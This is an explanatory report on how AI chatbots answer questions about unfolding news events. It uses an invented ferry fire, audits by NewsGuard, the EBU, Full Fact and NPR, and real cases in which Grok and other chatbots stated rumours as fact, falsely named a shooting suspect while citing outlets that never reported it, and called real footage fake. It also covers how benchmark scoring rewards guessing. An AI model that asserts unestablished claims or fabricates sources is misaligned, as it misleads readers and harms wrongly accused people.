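# How AI Answers About Unresolved Events Lead Readers to Conclude Too Early

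## What an unresolved event is, and how an answer can settle it too soon

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini what brought a plane down, who attacked a building, or why a payment network stopped working. In the first hours or days after such an event, often nobody knows the answer yet, but a chatbot can give one anyway. If its reply sounds final, readers may become more confident in one explanation than the evidence justifies, or may stop looking for more information.

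Research on this problem comes from several fields. Auditors have checked what chatbots write about current events. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying how people take in lists of causes, cautious wording and corrections. More recent experiments measure how people respond to AI answers that sound more or less confident.

An *unresolved event* is one where people want to know a fact that nobody has yet established. A fact is established when somebody holds evidence for it that others could check. An arsonist knows who lit the fire, but that knowledge alone doesn't establish it. Investigators sometimes withhold such evidence for a few days. The event is then technically resolved, but readers and chatbots can't tell, so the accurate answer is still that investigators have announced nothing.

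### Which facts are missing

In an invented case, a passenger ferry burns at night. By morning, officials have confirmed the fire and two injuries, but investigators have not named a cause. People on social media blame a battery, a fuel leak or arson. At eight o'clock, someone asks a chatbot, "What caused the fire?"

Five kinds of fact can be missing after an event: whether it happened, who did it, what caused it, what the motive was, and the toll of injuries and deaths. In the ferry case, we know that the event happened. The toll is only partly known, because the two confirmed injuries are a minimum and a third passenger may still go to a clinic. The cause is unknown and could remain so for a year, because accident investigations are slow. A motive can stay unknown even longer, since a court may convict someone without ever finding out why they did it.

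Some of these questions depend on the answer to another. If the fire was an accident, there is no culprit and no motive. Someone who types "Who set fire to the ferry?" has already assumed arson. Researchers call an untrue assumption of this kind a *false premise*, and a well-informed chatbot can correct one. On the first morning, though, the chatbot can't tell whether the premise is true. The best available reply is that nobody has shown that anyone set the fire.

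### What the model does not know and what nobody knows

A chatbot can lack a fact that is already public. Its language model learned from text collected up to some date, and the ferry burned after that date. To cover the gap, most chatbots use *retrieval*: they search the web and put what they find into the answer. But the search may return an article about another ferry, or an article published three hours before the investigators spoke.

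For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions to six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each question came from that day's BBC reporting and had five possible answers. The chatbots in one comparison picked the right answer 89% to 97% of the time with search on, and 51% to 61% of the time with search off. Even without search, they did far better than the 20% expected from blind guessing, although their training had ended before the events. Some of the questions depended on older background facts, and a model trained on a great deal of news can often pick the most likely option. So a model with no report of an event can still give a plausible answer that is often right, and the wording may not show that it was a guess.

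Every question in that study had an answer already in print, which was sensible for measuring accuracy but limits the scores to facts that had been reported. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always took the right answer from it. No source yet establishes the cause of the ferry fire. Better search would find more posts about batteries, and perhaps the investigators' statement that they have no finding yet. To answer correctly, the chatbot would then have to treat that statement as the answer. A system could score close to 100% on questions like the BBC ones and still handle this one badly.

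The two kinds of ignorance also call for different replies. If the search found no report on the cause, "I could not find a report on the cause" is accurate, and the reader should look elsewhere. If investigators have said they do not know, the reader should wait, because other sources will mostly offer rumours. A chatbot that writes "the cause is unknown" after a failed search tells readers that nobody knows the cause, even though it only failed to find a report.

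### When a conclusion is premature

Readers reach a *premature conclusion* when they believe one account more strongly than the evidence available at the time supports, or when they decide to stop looking because the matter seems settled. Researchers can measure both.

Researchers can measure belief as *credence*, which is how probable a person or a model takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. They can ask readers for their credence in the battery explanation before and after an answer, and compare it with the credence that the evidence supports. That supported credence is hard to determine for a single fire, where there may be no agreed value, but easier over many events. If readers give 80% to the first cause they hear about, and that cause proves right in 40 cases out of 100, they were on average 40 points too sure. In a laboratory, the experimenter writes the evidence and can set the supported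 credence in advance.

A correct conclusion can still be premature. Someone who was 90% sure at eight in the morning that the battery was the cause, based on a few anonymous posts, concluded too early even if investigators blame the battery a year later.

Early stopping is a behaviour, seen in whether the reader opens a source, runs another search or comes back the next day. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, reports that people who saw an AI summary in Google's results in March 2025 were less likely to click on links to other websites than people who saw no summary. This is consistent with early stopping but doesn't establish it, because the searches that bring up a summary may be the ones that need less follow-up. A person who reads that nobody knows the cause also has a good reason to close the page. To count a stop as premature, a researcher would also have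 to ask whether the person thought the matter was settled.

Survey answers loosely support this. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, only 4% of all respondents across 27 countries said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. But only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so that is a little under half of the users. People also don't report their own clicking reliably. Those who did click were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news, which suggests that some readers treat a chatbot's answer as something to check.

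A *hedge* is wording in an answer that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may", "reportedly" or "I am not sure". *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. A forecaster who says "70%" a hundred times and is right about seventy times is well calibrated. Measuring calibration takes many claims, so nobody can judge it from one answer. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known. The two differ for readers, who learn where the investigation stands from "investigators have not named a cause" but learn nothing about the event from "I can't help with that".

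### Three answers to one question

Here are three replies a chatbot might give at eight o'clock to "What caused the fire?"

> **A.** A battery on board overheated and started the fire.

> **B.** Known causes of ferry fires include batteries overheating and igniting, fuel leaking onto hot machinery, and arson.

> **C.** As of 8 a.m. today, officials have confirmed the fire and two injuries. Investigators have not named a cause. People online blame a battery, a fuel leak or arson. No official has confirmed any of these, and the cause may be something else.

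Answer A states one of the rumours as fact, so it may be false. A fact-checker working that same morning could mark it only as unsupported, not as wrong, and the reader cannot tell it from a sentence based on an official finding. Chatbots have made this kind of error about real events.

Answer B is harder to fault because every sentence in it is true, and would stay true if the investigators found that a pan of oil in the galley had started the fire. But because B answers a question about this fire, a reader will naturally assume that the cause is on its list. B also doesn't say that the investigators have named no cause, which is the most informative thing anyone could report that morning. And it has no *residual*, the "something else" category that holds every explanation a list does not name.

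The table uses invented numbers to illustrate what could go wrong. Suppose that of ten comparable past ferry fires, batteries caused two, fuel leaks three, arson one and other causes four. Suppose also that the posts are worthless as evidence, so this record is all anyone has to go on. The last two columns are guesses at what a trusting reader might believe after each answer.

| Cause | Credence the record supports | After answer A | After answer B |
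|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 20% | 85% | 30% |
| Fuel leak | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Arson | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Something else | 40% | 5% | 10% |

After A, the reader is 65 percentage points too confident that the battery was the cause. After B, their credence in arson has tripled without any evidence of a crime, and "something else" has gone from the most likely category to one they barely consider. They may well still feel open-minded, because no single cause stands out. Experiments would be needed to show how far a list really moves people in this way.

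Unlike B, answer C gives a time, the state of the investigation, the origin of the three theories and a residual. But it also repeats all three rumours, as B does, and it is the longest of the three answers. A reader who skims it may remember only "battery, fuel leak, arson" and could end up with the beliefs in B's column. The stated time also may not help someone who reads a screenshot of C in the evening, after the investigators have spoken. C is the most accurate of the three answers, but to know whether it works, somebody has to ask readers what they believe afterwards.

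### How many people ask chatbots about the news

The share of people who use chatbots for news is small and mostly rising. In the Digital News Report, weekly use rose from 7% of respondents in 2025 to 10% in 2026 across the countries surveyed, and 1% called AI their main source. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. A separate survey by some of the same researchers, reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), found that 9% used AI for news in six countries, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

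Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, also has figures for the United States. Its *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% never did. For 2026, the figures were 15% and 65%, according to *Опрос* (2026), a report on Pew's data by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Most of that growth was in people who answered "sometimes", up from 7% to 12%, while "often" rose only from 2% to 3%. In between, in February, *Americans and AI 2026* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 13% of US adults used chatbots to get news.

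These results seem to conflict with the Digital News Report, which, as the trade publication Press Gazette noted, shows that use of chatbots for news is not rising in the US or the UK. The surveys ask different questions, which may fully explain the discrepancy. If more people asked a chatbot about the news now and then, more would answer "sometimes" in Pew's survey, but the number of weekly users would change little.

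In a December 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 1% of US adults said they typically turn to a chatbot first for more information on a breaking event, compared with 36% for a preferred news organisation and 28% for a search engine. People who use chatbots for news tend to ask about stories they have already seen, with questions such as "What caused the fire?" In the Reuters Institute survey, the most common use was asking a follow-up question (42% of those who use chatbots for news), and the most common reason was wanting more depth or explanation.

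Search engines bring AI answers to many more people. Simon reports that 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer in search results in the previous week. Google turns off its AI Overviews, the summaries above its results, for some breaking-news searches and shows original reporting instead, but leaves them on for searches about a story's background. A search for the latest on the ferry might therefore return news articles, while a search for "how do ferry fires start" could return something very like answer B.

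In the survey Simon describes, 72% of people who used chatbots for news trusted them. Yet when people gave their reasons for using AI, 64% chose speed and ease, and only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that a third of Americans who got news from chatbots had difficulty telling what was true there, and another 42% were not sure whether they did.

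## What chatbots have told people about unfolding events

Real chatbots have stated rumours as fact, as answer A does in the ferry example. Reporters collected several such replies after an assassination in September 2025. After other events that year, they mostly found chatbots misstating facts that were already public. This is a different failure, because a correct answer was available.

### The Air India crash, June 2025

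Air India flight 171 crashed on 12 June 2025, shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London. Of the 242 people on board, 241 died. News reports that day correctly identified the aircraft as a Boeing 787, but nobody yet knew why it had crashed.

The same day, someone typed "last airbus fatal crash" into Google. According to NDTV's *How Is Airbus Not Suing Google?* (2025), the AI Overview above the results described the Air India crash but misidentified the aircraft as an Airbus A330-243. The date, the city and the number of people on board were correct, so a reader who checked one of those details might have trusted the rest.

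For *AI Overviews hallucinates that Airbus, not Boeing, involved in fatal Air India* (2025), Ars Technica ran several similar searches. Some summaries named Boeing, some named Airbus, and some mixed the two. The article's best guess at the cause of the error was that many reports on the crash mentioned Airbus as Boeing's main competitor. The wording of the original search, which asked for an Airbus crash, may also have contributed. Google removed the answer by hand and had told Ars Technica so by the end of the day.

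The manufacturer was public knowledge, so this error didn't present an open question as settled, but it could still mislead people about the question that was open. Several earlier crashes of Boeing 737s had made travellers pay attention to who built a plane, and a reader who thinks an Airbus crashed will wonder about the wrong company.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk, September 2025

Someone shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on Wednesday 10 September 2025. On Thursday the FBI offered up to $100,000 for information identifying the shooter. At 6:17 that evening it released new photographs of a man whose hat and sunglasses partly hid his face, according to a CBS News timeline. The public did not learn of a suspect until Friday, and Utah's governor named him at a briefing that morning. Michigan Public's *Officials say Charlie Kirk shooting suspect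 Tyler Robinson is in custody* (2025) quotes the governor as saying that the man's family had turned him in on Thursday night, so investigators had a suspect for some hours before the public knew.

CBS News found ten posts in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, misidentified the suspect in the Kirk assassination before officials released his name. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes one such reply, which begins "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" and then identifies a retired banker as the alleged suspect. None of those outlets had reported this. The man told *The New York Times* that he lived in Toronto and was there at the time of the shooting.

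The accusation may have started with an X account that impersonated a Fox television station in Reno, as Futurism reported. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found a post with more than 992,000 views that attributed the accusation to Fox News. Grok may therefore have picked up "Fox News" from the rumour, though that wouldn't explain why it also named CNN and *The New York Times*.

The list of outlets may be the most damaging part of the reply for readers. A careful reader could notice that Answer A about the ferry gives no source, but Grok's reply looked as though three newsrooms had confirmed the name. Yet the FBI was publicly offering a reward for information identifying the shooter, which was good evidence that nobody had officially done so. Some of Grok's replies called the reward a "hoax".

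Google's AI Overview also answered the open question. Late Thursday evening, a search for the last person to ask Kirk a question returned a summary that described that bystander as the FBI's person of interest. By Friday morning, the same search no longer returned the claim.

Grok also generated "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one, then warned that it appeared to be an AI image with distorted clothing and facial features. The originals didn't show the whole face, so anything the software added to the missing parts was a guess, though it looked like part of the photograph.

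Other errors concerned facts that were already public. CBS News found a dozen replies from the day after the killing in which Grok described Kirk as alive. The X account of Perplexity, an AI search company, made the same mistake. In one reply, Grok called the video of the shooting satire and described Kirk as "fine and active as ever". Grok also wrote that reports of the death "remain conflicting" after officials had confirmed it. This careful-sounding wording was wrong because it presented a settled question as open.

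The corrections came unevenly. Grok eventually replied that it had identified the wrong person, but by then X users were already sharing the man's name and face. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports a later Grok reply that said Kirk had been killed but still mentioned an "unrelated" meme video. Perplexity deleted one of its posts and later removed its bot from X. After the governor named the suspect, Grok gave contradictory answers about the suspect's party registration, which anyone could look up in the voter records.

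No court has yet decided who killed Kirk. On 1 September 2026 a Utah judge ruled that prosecutors had enough evidence to try the suspect for murder, and he has pleaded not guilty, as PolitiFact reported. The accusation against the man in Toronto was false regardless of the verdict.

### The Bondi Beach shooting, December 2025

In December 2025, attackers killed 15 people and wounded dozens at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A video showed Ahmed al Ahmed taking a gun from one of the attackers. Two days after the shooting, AFP, the French news agency, reported that Grok had described this clip as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park. In another reply, Grok misidentified a picture of al Ahmed as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and cited CNN among its sources. It also attributed another scene from the attack to a cyclone that had hit Australia earlier that year.

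AFP also reported NewsGuard's finding that Grok had labelled a real photograph of a survivor with blood on his face "staged" or "fake". People shared Grok's reply to support a false claim that the survivor was an actor.

In the first hour, someone who wasn't at the beach might not have been able to tell where a clip came from, so "I can't confirm where this was filmed" would have been a reasonable answer. AFP gives no times for Grok's replies, so it isn't clear how much checking others had already done. But early uncertainty didn't justify Grok's answers about the palm tree or the cyclone. Grok corrected the cyclone answer only after a user pressed it to look again. When AFP asked xAI, Grok's developer, for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies."

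### Why lucky guesses go unreported

The accusations in the Kirk case are the clearest examples among these errors of chatbots answering a question that was still open. Such answers aren't necessarily rare, because a reporter can show that a reply is false only after somebody has established the right answer. If a chatbot had guessed on Thursday that Kirk's killer was a young man from Utah, the guess would have matched the official description of the suspect by Friday. It would probably never have made the news, even though the chatbot had no good basis for it.

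Grok also gets a lot of attention in these stories, partly because its replies on X are public, while reporters can't browse ChatGPT's private conversations. These cases show that the errors happen. To estimate how often, researchers have to put the same questions to several chatbots and count all the answers, including the good ones.

### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has run such audits since 2024. For each round, its analysts choose ten false claims spreading online and test every chatbot on each claim with three prompts, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. They ask about the claim neutrally in an "innocent" prompt, ask for details as if the claim were true in a leading prompt, and try to get the chatbot to produce misinformation in a "malign actor" prompt. Each chatbot therefore receives 30 prompts,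 20 of which are leading or malicious.

The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to 0%. The table also includes the company's first audit, covered in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and the two rounds before August 2025.

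| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The drop in non-responses is fairly clear, from almost a third of the prompts to none, but the trend in false claims is much less clear. The share of all responses containing false claims was only five percentage points higher in August 2025 than in the first audit. Among responses that took a position, the false share was about 42% in the first audit, 26% in August 2024, 21% in July 2025 and 35% a month later. Each audit covers only ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the average substantially.

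While the rate of false claims doubled between the two Augusts, correct refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%. Non-responses disappeared, and their share went to false claims (17 percentage points) and refutations (14 points).

Differences between chatbots were larger than the change over the year. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its responses and Inflection's chatbot in 57%, according to The Decoder. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so these rates amount to three and 17 responses. Perplexity refuted every false claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 47% of its responses a year later.

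News conditions probably matter as well. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggested that July's better result might reflect a month with fewer fast-moving events. June had included a war between Israel and Iran. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) described a wartime rumour that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying into Iran. The data didn't show any such flight, and the airline concerned had denied it, but six days after the rumour appeared, six of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. They hadn't necessarily relied on obscure websites, since *The Telegraph* and the Australian outlet News.com.au had both carried the story.

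Later rounds don't show a clear trend either. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of the false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard's public summary of the May 2026 round gives no overall rate.

These percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary question gets a false answer. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the use of leading and malicious prompts on the grounds that real users include people with an agenda. Leading prompts are relevant to unresolved events because many people innocently ask questions like "Who set fire to the ferry?" Prompts designed to produce propaganda are much less relevant to a curious reader's experience.

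### Better results on foreign propaganda

Chatbots did fairly well in an experiment that the US public radio network NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026 and described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Researchers picked 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked six chatbots with web access a neutral question and a leading question about each story. On average, the chatbots refuted the false story about three-quarters of the time.

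All six chatbots corrected the false premise in the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled it. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. A reader could use that to judge how far to trust them.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them, although Google's summaries did much better than Microsoft Bing's. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

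NewsGuard's own audit of July 2025 also found a 75% refutation rate, even with malicious prompts included, so this result is weak evidence of progress since then. NPR's stories were also up to seven months old, so fact-checkers had time to publish. A chatbot asked in the first hour might have found only the false version.

Both tests also use only false claims, so a chatbot that rejected every surprising report would get a perfect score. That same chatbot would have told people that Charlie Kirk was alive after his death. An audit would need to include some surprising reports that are true to catch that mistake.

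### Asking before and after the fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began testing several models in February 2026. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about a claim they were checking, then put it to the models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. When they first asked, the reporters had an answer, but their article was not yet online for the models to find.

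In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. Some entries cover several models, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one version of Gemini treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok described a fire near Glasgow's main railway station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also put the fire in Tel Aviv, in an answer that looked researched because it named a street, a date in 2024 and an Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the video first.

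Fact checks helped in many cases. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after Full Fact published its check. Even after fact checks, two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from a Moon mission as real, and another still labelled genuine footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrote that Mamdani was not the mayor.

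OpenAI and Google both objected to how Full Fact tested their models. Its reporters used an application programming interface (API), which lets software developers send questions directly to a model. OpenAI said this was not the usual ChatGPT experience. It also said it mattered that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the chatbot "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them on the Gemini website.

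The companies are right that a consumer app may use a different model or search the web differently, so the 39 errors don't show what people using the apps would have seen. But Full Fact did test Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what was then Google's newest generation, and that model made several of the errors. Google ran its own check after Full Fact had contacted the company, when at least some of the fact checks were already online, so that check can't show what the website would have answered before then.

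### Ordinary news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test chatbots on questions from real audiences rather than on false rumours. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising.

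The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with 24% or less for each of the others. The 20% figure is a better guide than the 45% to how often chatbots misstate the news. The journalists worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their material, and they had asked the chatbots to use those organisations as sources where possible. Both could affect the ratings, although the report includes many example answers to support its criticisms.

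47% of the answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues unrelated to sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Death tolls change as rescuers find more victims, and Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates. The earthquake story was no longer developing quickly when the broadcasters asked about it, so early figures can cause errors even after better ones exist.

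Chatbots also sometimes rejected premises that were true. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini twice denied this had happened and suggested the user might be thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

The assistants almost never declined to answer. Across all 3,113 questions, including extra ones on local news, the broadcasters recorded 17 refusals, or 0.5%. In an earlier BBC test, the rate was 3%. Over the same period, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own results. Fewer refusals coincided with better answers here, unlike in NewsGuard's comparison of the two Augusts.

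An earlier study, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, tested what chatbots do when they can't find something. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published it in CJR in March 2025. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. All the excerpts were easy to find with a normal Google search, but the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

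When asked to identify articles from excerpts, ChatGPT named the wrong article in 134 of its 200 answers. It signalled doubt in only 15 of the 200 and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, so refusing was technically possible. This is not a typical news question, and the researchers ran each query only once. The test is still useful evidence about hedging, because the researchers had expected the tools to decline or express doubt when they couldn't determine the answer.

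### How the audits score "nobody knows yet"

None of these audits was designed to test questions that nobody could answer at the time. Full Fact's test came closest, but the answer existed and Full Fact had not yet published it. NewsGuard's method requires claims that it can prove false.

NewsGuard counts "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a non-response, and has included non-responses in its failure rate. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that Chinese chatbots failed to refute pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense when reliable evidence against a claim is available. But on the first morning after a fire, the same rule would penalise a chatbot for accurately reporting that nobody has established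 the cause.

Such rules can be a poor fit for an unresolved event, as the three ferry answers show. Suppose the arson rumour later turns out to be false. Answer C mentions the rumour and adds that no official has confirmed it. NewsGuard's rules count a false claim as misinformation even when it comes with a caveat, so an analyst might mark C as a failure. Answer B lists arson only as a known cause of ferry fires, so it might pass despite being less informative. The EBU's journalists had more freedom because they also rated context. One BBC journalist criticised a Gemini answer for lacking "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'".

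NPR's researchers considered where caveats appeared in chatbots' answers. They asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The reply said in its sixth paragraph that the chatbot had found no official confirmation, and repeated the warning at the end. NPR did not count such answers as successful refutations. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none, but doubted that it does much good after several paragraphs repeating the false story.

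That doubt is plausible but untested, because the audits scored only the text of the answers. Nobody showed people the Meta AI reply and asked how likely they now thought the story was, or whether they would look for another source.

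## Why a chatbot answers before the facts are known

When someone asks a chatbot what caused the ferry fire, the reply depends on what a web search returns that morning and on how a company trained the model months earlier. Either can lead the chatbot to name a cause that nobody has established. Because companies disclose little about how they build chatbots, much of the evidence comes from researchers who test the finished products from the outside or experiment on *open models*, which anyone can download and inspect.

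### What a search finds in the first hours

A search for the cause of the fire favours pages that mention a cause, and on the first morning most of those pages repeat rumours.

Early material about a real event can be just as lopsided. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and President Trump announced it that morning. The EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes pictures of Maduro under guard at an airfield that spread while the US government had released no official image of him in custody. A detection tool showed that Google's AI software had made some of them. Anyone who searched for a photograph of the capture then could have found plenty, none of them official. *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) points out that genuine photographs, which appeared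 later, showed Maduro with agents who were not wearing fatigues. One widely shared picture had shown soldiers in fatigues, and an X user said he had made it with AI.

The model then has to turn the search results into an answer, and experiments suggest that models give such material a lot of weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested models on prompts that contained the same false claim but attributed it to different sources. Models adopted the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was only the user's belief, and they were especially likely to adopt it when it appeared as the official result of a lookup tool. Web pages also reach a model through a tool, so a rumour may gain some authority just by appearing in the results.

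In the same experiment, when the prompt stated how accurate each source had been in the past, models more often followed the sources with better records. But an anonymous post about a battery has no such record.

Repetition can mislead models too. If twenty websites copy one post, a reader still has only one piece of evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that open models tend to favour a claim that several sources repeat, even over a claim from a source they would otherwise prefer. Telling the models to consider credibility and repetition before deciding weakened this bias but didn't restore their original ranking of the sources.

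### How chatbots handle same-day news

Suzgun and colleagues asked commercial chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each picked the right option at least 95% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 94%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90% and GPT-5 85%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, picked the right option 69% of the time.

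The chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They often answered Hindi questions from English pages that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots used the figure of 10% to 12% from English maritime reports.

The chatbots also did better when they had five options to choose from. On one day in April 2026, the researchers asked the same questions in both forms. Accuracy was 87% with the options and about 70% without them, and the version without options is closer to what happens when a person types a question.

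Finding the right source was the main difficulty. The researchers used three AI models to sort 1,497 errors by type, and 71.5% were retrieval problems. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it had found a page on the same subject with different details. In these latter cases, the answer often matched the page the chatbot had read, so a user who clicked the link would have found apparent support for a wrong answer.

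Only 1.5% of the errors came from dropping or misapplying a qualifier, such as writing "enacted" about a law that was only "proposed". That is encouraging for answers about unresolved events, which depend heavily on words like "suspected" and "unconfirmed". But the questions asked for specific facts already in print, such as a place or a number, so the chatbots had little chance to make this mistake on most of them.

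The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false premise. Four chatbots scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from a four-day period. Over the same four days, the researchers also took real English-language stories and changed one detail. One BBC story described nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the six *survivors* were, and the options included a description of the victims and "Insufficient information to answer".

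| Chatbot | Correct when the premise was false | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Guessing among six options would score about 17%, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance. It accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. Claude often detected the problem but still chose a wrong option. Each chatbot answered only 100 of these questions, which another AI model had written to be misleading, so the scores don't show how often chatbots answer ordinary questions wrongly.

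Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the chatbots take the user's version of events as true and then look for information that fits it. If so, "Who set fire to the ferry?" could lead a chatbot to pages about arson. In their test, published reports contradicted the false details, but on the first morning after the ferry fire no report would rule out arson, so a chatbot would have even less reason to question the premise.

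### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When a chatbot's search results are poor, it could say that it found nothing reliable instead of naming a cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of testing models discourages that reply. Most of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces these errors first to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, and a model that has never seen someone's birthday can still produce a date that looks right. The paper proves, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers also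 asked the chatbot DeepSeek for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The cause of a ferry fire that happened this morning isn't in the training text either, so a model could produce a plausible but wrong cause in the same way.

Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But developers want their models to score well against others on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

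In the invented record of ten ferry fires, fuel leaks caused three, so a chatbot that answers "a fuel leak" has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, this guess scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Under this rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model so in the question. The tester chooses a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is:

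*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The result is positive only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The fuel-leak guess then scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points on average, so the model does better to abstain.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a 30% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
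|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

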